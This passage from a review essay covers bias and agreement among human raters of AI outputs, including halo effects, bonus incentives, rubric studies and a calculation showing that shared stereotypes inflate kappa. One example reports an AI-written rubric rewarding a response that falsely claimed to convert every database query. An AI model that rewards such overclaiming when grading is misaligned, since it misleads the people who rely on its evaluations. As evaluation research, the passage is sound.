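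Assertive wording seems to influence raters in a similar way to appearance and identity cues, though it isn't one itself because it suggests no social group. The rater forms an impression of a knowledgeable speaker and then trusts what the speaker says. An expert-looking portrait might therefore have the same effect, but Hosking and colleagues didn't test one.

Hosking and colleagues also found what looks like a halo effect between criteria. Some responses belonged to a different prompt from the one shown. Raters marked these responses as less accurate, even though the instructions told them to judge factual accuracy regardless of the prompt. Breaking the judgment into yes-or-no questions therefore didn't stop a bad overall impression from affecting judgments of individual criteria. The researchers think that precise instructions, several examples and trained raters could reduce the problem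 but not remove it.

Financial incentives may not be enough to make people careful. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. A bonus for good performance had no consistent effect. People also accepted more wrong figures when they had to correct any they rejected.

This was a checking task, not preference rating, but the result about effort suggests a risk for companies that want more from their raters. If raters have to write a long explanation for one kind of verdict, some will choose another.

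### Rubrics for AI responses

Good rubrics can help raters agree. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), two people without special expertise scored 191 pieces of AI advice on three scales. They received a description of each score and worked examples, and took a test of whether they understood the instructions. Their weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.89 on two scales and 0.79 on the third. They agreed with the researchers' scores about as closely as with each other's.

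These figures are high, but nobody scored the same advice without the rubric, so the study doesn't show how much of the agreement came from the rubric. The examples and the test may have mattered as much as the written criteria. However, *LMUnit* (2024) reports that explicit criteria made human raters agree more.

Written criteria still leave room for interpretation. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) asked non-experts to apply criteria to pictures of items such as the Kasavu saree, a traditional garment from Kerala, India. One criterion was that the saree must not have "heavy embellishment". Raters had to decide what counted as heavy, and the agreement score for that criterion was only 0.58. Reibel's graders had the same difficulty with "sophistication".

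A poor rubric can also lead careful raters to the wrong answer. In *RubricBench* (2026), two experienced raters judged 100 pairs of responses. They picked the correct response 92% of the time with human-written rubrics, but with rubrics written by the AI model Gemini they did so only 61% of the time, which is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

In one example from the same paper, a user asked for code that would convert every query from one database language to another, which isn't realistic. The human-written rubric rewarded a response that admitted this, while an AI-written rubric rewarded the response that claimed to convert every query.

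A rubric could introduce a stereotype in the same way. If it asked for "professional language", raters who followed it might mark down a response in African American English, whatever they thought of the dialect.

### Why agreement is not fairness

None of these rubric studies measured demographic bias. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a rubric changes how much a face, name or dialect affects people's ratings of AI outputs, so the evidence that rubrics reduce bias comes from schools.

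Higher agreement can't stand in for that evidence, because a shared stereotype also makes raters agree. Suppose two responses are equally good and one carries a cue. If each rater independently picks the response with the cue with probability q, the chance that two raters agree is

q² + (1 − q)²

With no bias toward the cue, the two raters agree half the time. If each picks the response with the cue 80% of the time, they agree 68% of the time, and if both always pick it, they always agree. Kappa doesn't correct for this shared bias. If the cue appears equally often on the left and on the right, kappa rises from 0 to 0.36 as the rate of picking the cue goes from 50% to 80%. A rubric that removed the bias could therefore make the raters look less reliable.

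*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) had AI judges score text with a clarified version of a rubric. On one of three datasets, the judges agreed with each other more than with the original rubric, but their scores came no closer to human ratings.

A company could test a rubric's effect on bias by showing raters pairs of equally good responses in which only one has the cue, and giving half of the raters the rubric. If raters chose the response with the cue in 55% of comparisons without the rubric and 50% with it, the company would need about 1,600 independent comparisons in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.
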